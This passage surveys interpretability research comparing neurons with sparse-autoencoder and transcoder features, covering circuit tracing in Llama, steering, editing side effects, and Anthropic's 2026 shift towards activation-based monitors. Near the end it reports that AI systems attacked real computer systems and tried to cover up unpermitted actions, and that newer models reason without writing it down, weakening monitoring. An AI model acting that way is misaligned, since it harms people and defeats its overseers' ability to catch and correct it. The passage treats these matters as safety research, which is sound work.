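Researchers can also use neurons as their units without assuming that each has one meaning. The nonlinearity in an MLP block acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status that the axes of the residual stream lack. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested whether this makes neurons good units for tracing a particular behaviour in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026).

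They compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, on sentences that require a singular or plural verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each kind of unit, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units, that accounts for this preference. They measured the preference, m, as the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they replaced the activation of every unit outside it with that unit's average:

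faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every unit has its average activation. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 with nothing and 4.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the circuit's activations and leaves the other units unchanged. Its ideal value is 0. If other neurons could do what the circuit does, the preference would remain and the value would be high, so completeness can reveal redundancy that faithfulness alone would miss.

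Earlier comparisons underrated neurons partly because they treated each coordinate of the MLP block's output as a neuron. That output is the sum n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …, where nᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ is its vector of output weights. A single active neuron usually changes nearly all of the coordinates, so a function that belongs to one neuron appears to be spread over thousands of them. When Arora and colleagues used the activations n₁, n₂, … instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

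Sparse-autoencoder circuits were still somewhat smaller, but a better way of choosing neurons eliminated the difference. The usual method, integrated gradients, estimates a neuron's effect by averaging over several steps between two inputs, such as the singular and plural versions of a sentence. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which needs only one calculation because it treats the model as linear around the input, holding the attention weights and certain other factors fixed. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

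Neurons have a further advantage in such comparisons, because a circuit of neurons has no reconstruction error. An autoencoder never reconstructs activations exactly, and the researchers let its circuits include the leftover error as a unit, although nobody can interpret it.

The experiment is good evidence that explaining this behaviour does not require a learned dictionary. It provides little evidence about what the 200 neurons mean, because each could do something unrelated on other texts. The circuits are also much too large to read as diagrams. Even starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

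### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of the same model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful automatically generated descriptions. They sorted the 23 into six groups and steered the model by multiplying each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4.

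| Group | Neurons | One of the descriptions | Did steering change the top answer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. | yes |
| state | 6 | statehood | no |
| Dallas | 2 | primarily Houston | yes |
| Texas | 2 | none listed | yes |
| say a capital | 4 | "is" when referring to state capitals | yes |
| say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un" | yes |

The changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

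A few neurons can carry a step of reasoning, and sometimes changing one neuron is enough to disrupt it. But the groups are small distributed codes. In the Dallas group, one neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and neither one's description mentions Dallas. The researchers also chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions, so their account omits 234 other neurons with high scores.

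### Ablating, editing and searching

The "state" group shows what can go wrong with ablation. Its six neurons scored highly in the tracing, and their descriptions match a step the model must somehow perform, but steering them did not change the top answer. Other neurons may carry the same information, later layers may compensate, or the group may not do what its name suggests. A researcher who tested only these neurons might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent states here. Checking only the top answer can also miss an effect, because the probability of "Austin" could have fallen a long way without another word overtaking it.

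Editing has the opposite problem, since a change to one neuron can affect too much. If an editor adds a vector δ to a neuron's output vector, the block's output changes by nδ on every text where the neuron has activation n. Take the earlier example in which three neurons identify "social security", each also responding to 1,000 other phrases that do not overlap. To add δ after "social security", an editor has these two options:

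| Edit | Change after "social security" | Side effects | Sum of squared side effects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| add δ to one neuron | δ | δ on 1,000 phrases | 1,000‖δ‖² |
| add δ/3 to all three | δ | δ/3 on 3,000 phrases | 333‖δ‖² |

The second edit does a third of the damage by this measure, but it requires knowing about all three neurons. Editing a later neuron that is active only when all three are active could avoid the side effects altogether. Trying to stop Llama from saying "Austin" by weakening the neuron for words ending in "un" would run into the same difficulty, since it would presumably affect those words too.

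*Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a language model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, one at a time, and asked the model "Who are you?" after each change. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or about 4%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Roughly another 4% of the replies were off topic. A hard push can take a model outside its normal operation, so these results do not mean that thousands of neurons normally help determine its identity, but they do show that anyone editing a neuron needs to test for effects on questions unrelated to the neuron's description.

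The fourth use of single neurons is to search a model for something dangerous, such as deception. If the model encodes that concept over many neurons, a search through descriptions of individual neurons can miss it. Anyone who searched the 512 neurons of Bricken and colleagues' small model for Hebrew, for example, would have missed it.

Nanda raises a harder case, in which every neuron's description is correct. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. Descriptions of individual neurons do not reveal which combinations matter, and GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of MLP neurons, besides all the larger combinations.

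Cammarata also doubts that it makes sense to search for deception directly. He regards it as a useful starting point but expects the parts that contribute to deceptive behaviour to have a finer structure that matters for safety. He would map the whole network first, because understanding each neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. This may be easier in larger models, whose neurons he finds narrower and easier to recognise. Nobody has tested on a complete network whether such a map would reveal dangerous combinations.

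### Are dictionary features any better?

Sparse dictionaries are meant to solve these problems by giving each concept one unit, which researchers can label, remove or look for. However, dictionaries also have faults, including some of the same problems.

One fault is feature absorption. Suppose a model represents "deception" with direction w₁ and "phishing email" with a perpendicular direction w₂, both of length one, and every phishing email also counts as deception. On a phishing email, the activation vector is w₁ + w₂. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct it exactly in either of these ways:

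| Features in the dictionary that are active | Strengths | Total that the penalty counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| deception and phishing email | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| one feature with direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2 | √2 | 1.41 |

The penalty favours the second option. The dictionary may still have a general "deception" feature that activates on other texts, but it doesn't activate on phishing emails because the more specific feature represents the deception there instead. A monitor that watched only the general feature would miss those emails, and looking at the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

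Feature splitting is another problem with dictionaries, as the base64 features showed. Barez and colleagues list the known failures of sparse autoencoders as including splitting, absorption, duplicated features, features that never become active, and instability across seeds. Two dictionaries that differ only in their seeds, which fix the random starting weights, can end up with different features.

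*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* links this instability to neurons. Some transcoder features are close copies of a single neuron, which the researchers call neuron features. To qualify, a feature must both read from and write to nearly the same directions as the neuron. The researchers trained transcoders of several sizes with different seeds and counted how many features had a close match in another run:

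| Features in the transcoder | Neuron features | Neuron features with a match | Other features with a match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 256,000 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

At every transcoder size, about nine in ten neuron features reappear in another training run. The proportion of other features that reappear falls from about 9% in the smallest of these transcoders to about 1% in the largest. The researchers conclude that only neuron features are stable, which is slightly too strong, because half of the matched features in the largest transcoder are not neuron features. Still, a feature picked at random from a large transcoder is probably one that another training run would not have found.

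Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but in transcoders for the Gemma 3 models they account for 58% to 83% of feature activations in later layers. A neuron feature is usually active about a third as often as the matching neuron, on a subset of the same texts. So the feature seems to capture the neuron's stronger and clearer activity, and other features have to account for the rest.

In other tests, too, the remaining features look less like parts of the original model. The researchers compared how a small change in the input would affect the transcoder's output and the MLP block's output. The effects matched well for neuron features but poorly for the remaining features, whose weights had also stayed closer to their random starting values. This makes it more worrying that Korznikov and colleagues' partly random autoencoders scored almost as well on interpretability as ordinary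 ones. Shi and colleagues note that this result held for several kinds of evaluation, so a readable label is weak evidence that training has found something the network uses.

Dictionaries still have a clear advantage for narrow concepts. When *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested 1,500 two-word phrases, the best single neuron for each phrase separated it almost perfectly from the other text in the test, with an average score of 0.988 out of 1. But hardly any of those neurons had the phrase in their strongest example from general web text, while the best transcoder feature did 75.6% of the time. This agrees with the earlier evidence that language models spread compound words over several neurons, which is the kind of problem dictionaries were designed to address.

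The gap may narrow in mixture-of-experts models, which have many more neurons but use only some of them for each token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, neurons passed the same check for 20.1% of phrases.

Which units work better also depends on the purpose. The researchers built simplified models that kept only the most active neurons at each position and applied a trained linear correction. These models matched the original's predictions more closely than models with transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the MLP outputs better. Some of what a transcoder captures therefore has little effect on the model's behaviour. But in graphs that trace a prediction back to the input, one family of transcoders explained more than neurons did when only 10 to 100 units per token were active.

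### Anthropic changes its priorities

By the end of 2026, completely decomposing networks was no longer the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which had produced much of the work on superposition and dictionaries. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved its focus to work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

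One reason was that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. Lindsey also cites changes in the models themselves. Developers can often catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning, but more of that reasoning is now unwritten. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at reasoning without writing it down than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that inspect internal activations have therefore become more urgent.

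The team also spends more time investigating unwanted behaviour after it happens. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was representing when it acted, or which part of the context influenced it. They may find this out without first decomposing the whole network.

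Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move a year earlier. In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Lewis Smith and other members of the team described a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI go well.

One method Anthropic now favours is the natural language autoencoder, in which Claude learns to describe its own activations in readable text. Because the description starts from a whole pattern of activity, the method doesn't require a concept such as deception to have its own neuron or dictionary feature. But as with GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, the text may be plausible without matching what the network is doing. Lindsey reports that such tools are proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on them in production, though they are not yet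 reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
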